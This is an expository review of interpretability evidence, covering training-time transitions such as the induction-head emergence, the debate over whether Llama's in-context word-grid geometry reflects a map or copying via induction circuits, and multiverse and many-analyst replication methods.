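A jump in the second measure may still reflect a schedule that all the runs share. To check, the analyst can mismatch the runs, for example by aligning run 3's curve to the time of run 7's event. If the jump stays just as sharp, the data don't show that the two measures are linked within each run. This check works only if the event happens at different times in different runs.

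### The induction-head transition

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known claim of a transition during language-model training. The study followed 34 transformers of various sizes and designs. In those with more than one layer, four measures changed together between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

- In-context learning, which they measured as how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms).
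- Some heads began to act as induction heads, judging by where they attended in repeated sequences of random tokens.
- The curve of the training loss had a small bump, a stretch of steeper improvement.
- A PCA plot of the losses on 10,000 separate tokens made a sharp turn.

Olsson and colleagues chose the interval from the in-context learning score alone, so the other three measures provide some independent support. The attention scores provide the strongest support, because the bump and the PCA plot come from the loss, as the in-context learning score does. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of the four changes. They are a useful control for the PCA plot, since a turn produced by the projection alone could have appeared in their paths too.

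The interval did not match any scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings. This matters for Pythia because 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is about steps 1,200 to 2,400, close to the end of the learning-rate warm-up.

Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that each head could search for a token by the one before it. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Changing when the transition happens is better evidence of a link than seeing it at the same time in many runs.

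The larger models in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" had only 15 checkpoints. Two unrelated jumps, each equally likely to fall in any of the 14 gaps between checkpoints, would share a gap about 7% of the time. A coincidence across dozens of models is implausible, but the paper acknowledges that the jumps could plausibly have a common cause. For example, the models might have learned to combine layers at that point, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

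Later experiments on small models support the connection. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers that at first guessed between the two labels in their prompt, then suddenly reached almost perfect accuracy as induction circuits formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a minimal model to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which together form an induction head. When only those three could change, the induction head still emerged, slightly faster than when all 19 could.

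In larger models, induction heads only partly explain in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) follows seven Pythia models through training and finds that induction heads appear at about step 1,000. Function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, appear at about step 16,000 and strengthen gradually. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt starts to improve when induction heads appear but continues to rise throughout training.

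### Loss-landscape complexity during training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages without choosing a behaviour in advance. They used the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely a network's weights can change without increasing its loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

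$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If a network had a single weight $w$ and its loss were $w^2$, the volume would be $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda$ would be 1/2. For a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near the minimum, $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. In a real network, Hoogland and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by sampling weights near each checkpoint, with a preference for low loss, and measuring how much the loss rose on average.

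Dividing training at the points where the estimated coefficient levelled off gave five stages for a two-layer language model. Heads that attend to the previous token developed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Other seeds gave similar divisions. The boundaries came from the coefficient alone, so the attention measures are an independent check on them.

The five stages cover all of training, so every change has to fall in one of them. The informative test is whether changes begin and end near the stage boundaries. These boundaries depend on a threshold for how flat the curve must be on a logarithmic time axis. The slope on that axis is the linear-axis slope multiplied by the training step, so a slow rise late in training may not count as a pause even if it would on a linear axis. The coefficient describes the weights, so evidence about representations has to come from other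 measures.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in four models trained in the same setting from different seeds. The evidence is UMAP plots of how sensitive the attention heads are to individual tokens, and averages for each type of token pattern. The averages are the better evidence because they don't depend on the UMAP layout.

### The syntax transition in BERT

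In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three seeds and found a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, rose soon afterwards. Both changes appeared in all three runs, and they persisted when measured with continuous scores and when plotted against the size of the weights instead of the training step.

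To date each change, Chen and colleagues took the step $t$ that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

where $f$ is the measure and $\Delta$ a fixed distance. This finds where the curve bends upwards most. Like a best-fitting step, such a point exists in any curve, so the evidence that the changes were abrupt has to come from the curves themselves.

One study tested the role of an attention pattern in BERT by rewarding or penalising it during training. After 100,000 steps, BLiMP accuracy was 74% in ordinary models and 67% in models trained with the penalty throughout. Rewarding the pattern left accuracy at 74% and raised the loss considerably. Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps gave 75%. The lower accuracy under permanent suppression supports the view that the pattern helps BERT learn grammar, but the loss also rose, so part of the fall may come from more general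 damage. Across ordinary seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with ability, so it can't explain why some runs do better than others.

Chen and colleagues caution that the jump might disappear with a better architecture or better optimiser settings, because poor settings can make training unstable. Testing this requires varying the learning rate, warm-up and other settings, with several seeds for each configuration, because adding seeds alone would leave the settings unchanged. Chen and colleagues also found similar curves in the MultiBERTs, a separately trained set of BERT models. However, Fehlauer and colleagues note that those models have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so we can't use them to see what happened just before the drop.

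### Runs that split into two groups

Seeds may also differ in whether a transition happens at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found clusters among small addition models and a similar split in a partly retrained language model. The researchers reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds, then trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. One group of copies scored near 0% on the exam because they did not answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss instead of accuracy. The overall training loss showed no split, so a normal-looking loss curve does not rule one out.

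In a separate grammar task, three-layer models all scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%. If seven in ten six-layer runs had succeeded, both sizes would have averaged 70%, even though no six-layer run scored near that. A study of a transition should therefore report how many runs went through it as well as the average size of the change. These experiments varied model size and training data, so they don't show that the successful runs improved suddenly during training.

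Flagging runs more than two standard deviations from the average, a common rule for outliers, can miss groups of failed runs. If two of ten runs fail equally badly and the other eight succeed equally well, each failure is only 1.9 standard deviations below the average. With a failure rate of 20%, five seeds also have a 33% chance of containing no failures.

### How much a few seeds can show

When all $k$ runs show a transition, the lowest true rate $p$ still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies $p^k=0.05$. For five runs, $p$ is about 55%, because at that rate all five would show a transition only 5% of the time.

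| Runs, all showing the transition | The true rate is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single failure lowers the limit considerably. Nine successes in ten only support a true rate above 61%. Chen and colleagues' three BERT runs support a rate above 37% for that training setup, although the MultiBERTs add some further evidence.

The calculation treats the runs as independent draws from one training setup, so it doesn't estimate the rate for other datasets or model families. It also doesn't test the analysis. If plotting on a logarithmic axis makes gradual learning look like an S-shaped curve, it will do so in every run.

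The timing of a transition is uncertain for the same reason. If $n$ runs have different onset times, the chance that the next run's onset falls between the earliest and latest so far is

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

That is 50% with three runs, 67% with five and 82% with ten.

Extra training runs take the least compute when the models are small, and van der Wal and colleagues found that their probe measures followed similar curves at every model size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But two of their runs failed, both at the largest size, and none of the 40 runs at smaller sizes failed in that way.

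## Testing what a reorganisation does: the word-grid experiments

Repeating a training run can show that a change recurs, but not that the network depends on it. Researchers have tested for such dependence in unusual detail in the word-grid experiment. Park and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B suddenly rearranges its representations of 16 unrelated words to match an invisible grid. Other researchers have since disputed whether the model uses that arrangement to predict the next word.

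### Accuracy and energy in longer prompts

Each prompt is a random walk, so the next word can be any grid neighbour of the current one. Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to those neighbours. If "apple" has the neighbours "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its accuracy is 0.7. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy reaches about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. Spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.20.

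The Dirichlet energy is low when the average activations of neighbouring words are close together. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the graph's structure and then uses it to make predictions. They found the same order on a ring of 10 words, on a hexagonal lattice of 30, and in other Llama and Gemma models.

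The evidence for a sudden change comes mainly from accuracy. Plotted against context length on a logarithmic axis, accuracy rises slowly and then faster. Park and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to this curve, and the break between them came later for larger graphs. But such a fit will find a break in any curve that bends. They also write, in their caption for the energy curves, that the model "continuously develops task representation".

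### The effect of the averaging window

To compute the energy, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens, or over the whole prompt if it was shorter. This can lower the energy even if the representations don't change. Suppose each activation of word $i$ is a fixed vector $m_i$ plus independent noise with average squared length $S$. If each average covers $k$ occurrences, the expected squared distance between two averages is

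$$\lVert m_i-m_j\rVert^2+\frac{2S}{k}.$$

As the window fills, $k$ grows and the second term shrinks. Going from 5 to 50 occurrences reduces it tenfold. Once the window is full, $k$ stops growing, so this effect can't explain any fall in energy after the first 50 tokens.

Measuring the energy relative to the spread of the words helps rule out this effect. Park and colleagues did this by centring the representations and dividing them by their standard deviation, and the curves looked similar but noisier. Lepori and colleagues used the ratio of the energy to the total squared distance among all the words. For pure noise on a four-by-four grid, that ratio stays near 0.19 however many occurrences each average covers, so a clearly lower ratio is evidence of structure. In Lepori and colleagues' four Gemma 3 and OLMo-2 models, distances between representations matched distances on the graph best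 after 100 to 1,600 tokens, when the window was already full.

As a different control, Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, averaged the activations from the last four occurrences of each word instead of using a 50-token window, so the number of activations in each average stays constant once every word has occurred four times. The grid still appeared, so the gradual filling of the 50-token window doesn't create the grid, although it may exaggerate the early part of the energy curve.

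### The memorisation baseline and the first causal check

A model could also do this task by copying. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the prompt, it can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Park and colleagues tested this with a simple baseline. If all $n$ words are equally likely at every position, the chance that a given word has occurred within $l$ tokens is

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l.$$

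The baseline assigns perfect accuracy to words that have already occurred and zero to the rest. On a 25-word grid it reaches 0.87 after 50 tokens and 0.98 after 100. A second version requires a word to have occurred twice. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve, and on hexagonal lattices it was generally below both.

This rules out a model that copies perfectly after one or two examples, but not one that copies weakly at first and improves with more examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which repeats the task on other models, treats its reference curves only as a guide to when copying becomes possible. It also assigns new words to the grid in each of 200 trials, which guards against results that depend on one arrangement.

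Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary intervention. They changed the last word's activation so that its position along the first two principal components matched the average for another word, and checked whether the model now predicted that other word's neighbours. On the grid, its top prediction was one of them 57% of the time, or 68% when they changed three components. The figure was 17% with no intervention and 16% with a random vector. (Their hexagonal results seem to be in the wrong columns, because the printed probabilities are too high to be compatible with the printed hit rates.)

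The intervention shows that these components affect the model's predictions, but not that the model reads them as a position on a grid. The components separate the 16 word averages, so they also help identify the word. If changing them makes the model treat "apple" as "house", a copying mechanism will predict whatever followed "house" earlier.

### The induction-circuit explanation

In a 2026 reply on ICLR Blogposts, Arditi argued that Llama does solve the task by copying, using a known mechanism called an induction circuit. When "bird" follows "apple", a previous-token head adds information about "apple" to the activation at "bird". When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to the position with this information and raises the probability of "bird". Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so every word copied in this way is a valid prediction.

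To test this, Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they showed each pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens. He then switched off the highest-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero.

| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
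| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The grid was still visible in the PCA plot after Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads, so the grid alone is not enough for high accuracy. It was no longer visible after he removed the top 32 previous-token heads, but that result is harder to interpret. Removing those heads takes away both the grid and the information that induction heads search for, and either loss could have lowered accuracy. Arditi also judged the grid by eye and did not report its energy after the ablations.

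A large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the removed component does the copying itself. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the top induction head in Pythia-70M changed a score for in-context copying by 1.41, while removing the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each token separately, changed it by 2.16. Arditi's random heads control for the number of heads removed, but not for damage to other important parts of the network.

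### How neighbour mixing produces a ring

Arditi explains the grid as the result of previous-token heads mixing each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Averaging over many occurrences then gives the word's own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors. He applied this rule once to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Their PCA plot was a shapeless cloud before the mixing and showed a clear grid afterwards.

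The calculation is simplest on a ring, where every word has two neighbours. Let $e_i$ be a random vector of length 1 for word $i$. In thousands of dimensions, such vectors are almost perpendicular. Adding half of each neighbour gives

$$v_i=e_i+\tfrac12e_{i-1}+\tfrac12e_{i+1},$$

which has squared length $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac32$. Two neighbours each contain half of the other's vector, so their dot product is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ and their cosine is 0.67. Words two steps apart share only half of the word between them, which gives a dot product of $\tfrac14$ and a cosine of 0.17. At three steps they share nothing and the cosine is 0.

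With 16 words, PCA of the mixed vectors places the words in a circle in the correct order. The first two components explain 37% of the variance, compared with 13% before mixing. The squared distance between neighbours falls from 2 to 1, so the Dirichlet energy halves. This happens without any process that infers the shape of the ring.

It also weakens a theoretical argument for the original interpretation. Park and colleagues proved that representations with the lowest possible energy, under conditions that stop them collapsing to a point, have the graph's smoothest patterns as their leading principal components. Llama's first two components matched those patterns on the grid with cosines of 0.95. But neighbour mixing on the ring produces the same kind of pattern, so we can't conclude from the match that the model is minimising energy.

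Llama's activations also provide direct evidence of mixing. When Arditi plotted individual activations instead of averages, those for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words. He acknowledges that his toy model is much simpler than the network. A real attention head transforms the previous word's activation before adding it, and the network does this across many heads and layers.

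### Why the grid appears late

Arditi's account does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt. Park and colleagues used 16 prompts at a time, one starting at each word, so at 50 tokens per prompt the batch would include each step between neighbours about 17 times in each direction. If the strength of the mixing were constant, that should be enough to show the grid. But the grid becomes clear only after many more tokens, so either the mixing grows stronger as the prompt gets longer or other differences between the words shrink.

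*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study. The theory assumes that attention connects each word to a fixed set of words, such as its neighbours. As the prompt grows, a word's activation at position $k$ comes within $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ of a fixed vector, where $\gamma$ is a constant. Each layer then averages these vectors over connected words, and repeating this across layers smooths out differences between neighbours. The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero.

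The theory assumes the attention pattern without explaining how it forms. Yang and colleagues report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. Their limit on the distance halves each time the prompt becomes four times as long. The theory could therefore explain a grid that slowly becomes clearer, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden reorganisation.

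The plot may add to the delay, because the grid could exist in later components before it appears in the plotted ones. Park and colleagues found something similar when they placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The usual order of the week appeared in the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

### Removing the grid's directions

Ransome tested the grid's role more directly by removing the directions that contain it. Ten walks over one fixed arrangement of words gave ten PCA planes, and three directions captured 93.3% of the variation among the components that define those planes. Removing these three directions lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas accuracy was 89.7% after removing three random directions.

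Ransome concludes that the geometry contributes to the model's performance. But the control is weak, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.07% of the variance in the activations. A fairer comparison would remove three other directions with as much variance as the grid's, such as directions that distinguish the words without placing neighbours together.

The induction-circuit account also predicts a drop in accuracy. The grid's directions contain some of the information about the previous word that induction heads need to find the right position, so removing those directions would impair copying even if the model never used the overall arrangement.

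Combining interventions did not resolve this. Ransome switched off the top 32 "copy heads", which seem to be Arditi's previous-token heads, and accuracy fell to 28%. Also removing the grid's directions lowered it to 20%, about chance. The second drop shows that those directions still contained useful information with the heads off, but other heads could have supplied information about the previous word. Ransome also says Arditi destroyed the geometry by ablating induction heads, but the grid survived that ablation.

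Another of Ransome's results supports neighbour mixing. Different walks over the same arrangement produced grids in similar planes. When Ransome moved the same words to new positions, the planes barely overlapped. Mixing predicts this because it makes each plane depend on which words are neighbours. If the model placed words into a general-purpose map, the planes should have stayed more alike.

### Whether the model can use the grid for other tasks

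If the models had learned a usable map, they should be able to answer other questions about the grid. Lepori and colleagues first changed the original task slightly, putting the walk either in the model's own partly written reply, which it had to continue, or in a user's message asking for the next word. The models reliably gave valid next words in the first case but struggled in the second, although the geometry was equally good in both.

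This fits the copying account. In the first case, the last word of the walk comes immediately before the prediction, so an induction head can match it to its earlier occurrences. In the second, formatting tokens separate the last word from the prediction, so an induction head that matches on the current token finds no useful match.

In a second task, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. Accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid for rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, randomly choosing a neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule from examples. The words' representations also reflected the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the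 representations are largely inert in these tasks. The reasoning models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on words arranged in a line but poorly on grids.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park, 2026) qualifies that conclusion. The researchers added up to 32 complete demonstrations to the prompt, each containing a walk over a new arrangement of fruit names and examples of moving two steps to the right. Accuracy on the final question improved for three Qwen3 models on all five graph shapes.

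The measures of geometry, normalised energy and the accuracy of a probe trained to identify neighbouring words, barely changed. But the activations shifted in a direction almost perpendicular to the ones the probe had used. The probe's directions also changed, at least in part, and a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that the probe used in each kind of prompt, retraining the probe and repeating the erasure for up to 20 rounds. Compared with erasing random directions, this did more damage when the prompt contained demonstrations. So a model can rely on the structure to different degrees at the same energy, and low energy alone is weak evidence about whether the model relies on it.

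Their control leaves some doubt about what the model was using because, as they point out, random directions don't control for other information relevant to the task. Their baseline for the probe was pure noise, which scored about 0.5. The score is the chance that a neighbouring pair looks closer than a non-neighbouring pair. The mixed vectors on the 16-word ring would score about 0.74 even after a random projection to two dimensions. A baseline with neighbour mixing would show how much more structure the probe detects than mixing alone produces.

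### Attempts to rule out copying

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-27B does more than copy. They used a six-by-six grid and ended each prompt with a five-word walk that shared no four-word sequence with the earlier text. The model still favoured valid neighbours. Including the test walk once earlier in the prompt made almost no difference, and they concluded that the model doesn't rely solely on copying.

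However, an induction circuit needs only pairs of words. A 1,024-token walk crosses each of the grid's 60 connections about 17 times, so one more appearance of a pair should have little effect on a model that copies pairs. A stronger test in the same study groups 64 words into 16 sets of four, places the sets on a grid and withholds some word pairs. Success on that test could still have a simpler explanation, because the words in each set have related meanings and an attention head might copy what followed a similar word.

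Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between walks on a grid and on a ring. They argue that the model both copies from the prompt and infers the structure of the graph. Part of their evidence is that the model takes longer to learn the grid than the ring, and longer still when more of the prompt comes from the ring. But copying alone could produce both effects. The grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so a walk of the same length covers each connection less often on the grid, and adding more ring walks leaves fewer examples of the grid.

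Their energy measurement also doesn't support the claim that the geometry and accuracy changed together. Lower energy means that neighbours are closer, but the energy rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens. This rise is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, so there was no clear change. On the same scale, unrelated random vectors on a 16-word ring would score about 1.07, and the ring with neighbour mixing would score 0.40.

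For their main geometric argument, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used the same 16 words in both graphs. When half the prompt came from each graph, they found the grid and the ring in separate, perpendicular sets of principal components. They say an induction circuit would instead produce one blended representation. They did not simulate neighbour mixing on two graphs to check this, and a simple calculation gives a counterexample.

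Number the words from 0 to 15. Join them in one ring in numerical order, and in another in steps of five (0, 5, 10, 15, 4 and so on). If half the walk comes from each ring, the average for each word contains a quarter of each of its four neighbours:

$$v_i=e_i+\tfrac14\left(e_{i-1}+e_{i+1}+e_{i-5}+e_{i+5}\right),$$

where the numbering returns to 0 after 15. PCA puts the second ring in the first two components, with 34% of the variance, and the first ring in the next two, with 20%. Each remaining component has at most about 6%. The vectors are blended, but PCA separates the rings because words that are close on one are generally far apart on the other. The two planes are perpendicular because PCA components always are. A simulation with the actual grid and ring would show how closely mixing reproduces the published plots.

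### What patching and steering show

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened in the network using activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match. They used pairs of 1,400-token prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended with the same word. They copied the final activation from the grid run into the ring run and measured how far the model's preference moved towards grid neighbours, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

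The high values in late layers are expected. The model computes its next-word prediction from the final position, so by layer 30 of a 32-layer network the activation there contains most of the prediction. Copying that activation transfers the prediction whether it came from a map or an induction circuit.

They tried to rule out copying by looking separately at grid connections that had not occurred in the ring prompt. From layer 26 onwards, patching also made the model favour these neighbours. But the connections could have occurred many times in the grid prompt, which supplied the patched activation, so patching would also have carried over any prediction an induction circuit had made there. To rule this out, the connections would have to be missing from both prompts.

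For activation steering, Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts, then added the difference to activations in new ring prompts. Adding five times the difference moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it by 2%, and a vector computed with shuffled graph labels moved it by −0.6%. Subtracting the difference moved the preference in the opposite direction.

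These are good controls for the possibility that any large disturbance would have the same effect. They show that the direction contains information about the type of graph and can influence the prediction. But adding the difference at its natural size had an effect of only 9%, so most of the model's usual preference depends on something else. The direction also had much less effect on neighbours that had not appeared in the ring prompt, so it may represent a general difference between the two kinds of prompt rather than a map of which words are connected.

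### By-product or function

The word grid is not just an artifact of the analysis, because it appears with different ways of averaging and switching off previous-token heads disrupts it. There is less support for calling it a sudden reorganisation, because the clearest break is in accuracy on a logarithmic axis and no study has compared a sudden change in the geometry with a gradual one.

For next-word prediction, the evidence favours the view that the grid is a by-product. The model seems to use information about the previous word at individual positions, and the grid appears when a researcher averages over those positions. This explains why removing the grid's directions lowers accuracy, and why the grid can survive when accuracy falls. Matsutani and colleagues give some evidence that similar structure has a function in a different task, where the prompt contains demonstrations.

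A more precise ablation could test this explanation. For each word, a researcher could shift all its activations by the same amount within the grid's directions, so that the 16 averages coincide but the differences between "math" after "plane" and "math" after "egg" remain. A second intervention would replace each activation's position in those directions with the average for its word, which would keep the grid but remove the information about the previous word. The second intervention should lower accuracy more if the model copies, and the first should lower it more if the model uses the grid as a map.

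## Independent replication and the evidence a claim needs

Much of what researchers know about the word grid comes from people outside the original study, who changed the averaging, switched off attention heads and gave the models new tasks. "Replication" covers all of this and several other kinds of repetition, and each kind detects different errors.

### Kinds of replication

The least demanding kind of replication is re-running the original code on the original data. This finds bugs, missing files and settings that the paper left out. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran seven methods from a published library for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections behind a behaviour. One method stopped with an error in all 220 attempts on the library's own standard task. But a successful re-run also reproduces every artifact, including any result created by the averaging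 window.

Re-analysing the same activations with other methods can expose an artifact of the similarity measure, the projection or a threshold, but it can't reveal a problem with the prompts or an unusual training run, because the activations still come from the same prompts and run.

Repeating the study on new training runs tests whether the change recurs, but an artifact of an unchanged pipeline can recur too.

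A finding is hardest to dismiss as an artifact when another team confirms it with a different method on different models, because the two studies then share fewer possible errors. The evidence for the induction-head transition comes close to this standard, because several groups have since seen induction heads form early in training in models that Olsson and colleagues did not study.

### Agreement between pipelines that share data

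Ten analyses of the same activations may all find a transition at the same step. How much this adds to a single analysis depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If each has the same error variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, then averaging $m$ pipelines is as accurate as averaging

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.8$, ten pipelines are worth 1.22 independent ones and 180 pipelines are worth 1.25. No number of further pipelines can raise that above $1/\rho$.

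The correlation between pipelines comes from whatever they share, such as the training run, the prompts, the layer and the averaging. Averaging is easy to overlook because it happens early. Most analyses of the word grid, for example, average over many occurrences of each word, which may be the only reason the grid is so clear. A researcher can list every step from prompt to plot and mark the ones that never varied, since agreement between the pipelines does not test those steps.

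### Running every defensible pipeline

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher tests one hypothesis with every combination of methods that a competent analyst could justify. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to plot the results, traces the method to a 2016 proposal by Steegen and colleagues in psychology. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares the possible analyses to the leaves of a decision tree. An ordinary paper reports only one of these analyses, and a result that holds in only a few of them is not robust.

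A study of context length could use any of three similarity measures, three reductions (none, PCA or an SAE), four layers and five averaging windows. That makes $3\times3\times4\times5=180$ pipelines, each giving an estimate of the size and position of the jump. The researcher reports all 180 as a distribution, commonly with a specification curve, which plots the estimates from smallest to largest and marks underneath which choices produced each one.

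Suppose 120 pipelines find a transition and 60 do not. If the 60 are exactly the ones that measure nearest neighbours, the result is still informative, because it suggests that distances changed while each point kept the same neighbours. If the 60 are spread across every measure, layer and window, the finding depends on particular combinations of these choices and deserves much less trust. The totals are the same in both cases, so a study needs to report the breakdown too.

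Mahale's flip rate expresses the disagreement as one number. It is the probability that two different pipelines, drawn at random, lead to different conclusions:

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of pipelines and $n_c$ the number that lead to conclusion $c$. For 120 against 60, $F$ is 0.45. Two analysts who each chose a defensible pipeline at random would contradict each other almost half the time.

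The 180 results are not independent, so a significance test can't treat them as a sample. A valid alternative is to run all 180 pipelines on each null model and compare the median jump in the real network with the medians from the null models.

The result also depends on which pipelines the researcher includes. *IPMAN* mentions a study with 3.6 billion combinations, which Auspurg criticised in 2025 for overstating uncertainty because many of the combinations were poorly justified. A transition study should exclude uncorrected CKA on 200 inputs and CCA with fewer inputs than dimensions, because they would add disagreement that isn't evidence about the network. It is also a mistake to assume that the remaining pipelines are sound. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that its method assumes every pipeline is correct, and if they all have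 the same flaw, their results may agree closely and still be wrong.

*Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (2024) examines variation in the models as well as in the analysis, and reports that small changes to training settings can radically alter the structure of a model's internal representations. If two models perform equally well with very different representations, neither model's geometry explains the performance.

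### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale's own study is the largest interpretability test of this kind described here, although it concerns circuits, not transitions. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit responsible for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale ran the search in 15,840 ways, taking every setting from published code. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers responsible and the size of the circuit.

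Just under half of the searches, 7,561, produced a circuit. The flip rate was 73.2%. About 48% of the statements attributed the behaviour to early layers and 44% to late ones. Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. Standardising the prompt sample lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a researcher who checked the result only by drawing new prompts would probably have missed most of the instability.

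Mahale explains that the headline figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and large circuits tend to lead to different statements from small ones. Among circuits of equal size, statements about layers alone differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. Before this adjustment, the real circuits had looked less consistent than random ones. A multiverse of transition studies could go wrong in the same way if, for example, pipelines with long averaging windows retained fewer data points, so it should also compare results within groups of similar pipelines.

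The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the surviving results came from a single metric. It still shows that varying one setting at a time can greatly understate how much the conclusion depends on the analysis.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

A multiverse analysis includes only the choices its designer thought of. In many-analyst studies, separate teams receive the same data and choose how to analyse it. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) reported the conclusions 70 teams drew from brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team answered nine yes/no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task.

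No two teams used the same workflow. For five of the nine hypotheses, between 21.4% and 37.1% of teams reported a significant result. On average across all nine, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split. Researchers who bet on the outcomes in a prediction market, including those who had analysed the data themselves, expected too many positive findings. Nine hypotheses are a small sample for judging a market, though.

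The study found agreement between analysts as well as the disagreement people usually cite it for. *Go Figure*, a paper on brain-imaging plots, points out that the teams' statistical maps agreed much better before anyone applied a threshold. For 32 teams, the map correlated above 0.7 with the average map, and combining the maps revealed a consensus on which regions were active. Much of the disagreement came from turning similar maps into yes/no answers. If two teams' statistics are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 and the cut-off is at the mean, the teams will give opposite answers about 20% of the time. Interpretability researchers who want to compare transition claims should therefore exchange the full curves as well as the yes/no answers.

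Agreement on a verdict can be misleading when teams measure different things. In The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers*, the organisers of a 2026 event describe asking teams which of three mouse brain areas had the most ripples, which are short bursts of fast electrical activity. Twelve of 17 teams found no difference between the areas. But some of the 12 had detected almost no ripples, and others up to ten a minute in each area. The teams had defined ripples differently. They agreed more on a question about decoding, which the organisers attribute to classification accuracy being a well-defined number. Asking whether a representation reorganised is closer to the ripple question, because reorganisation can also be defined in different ways.

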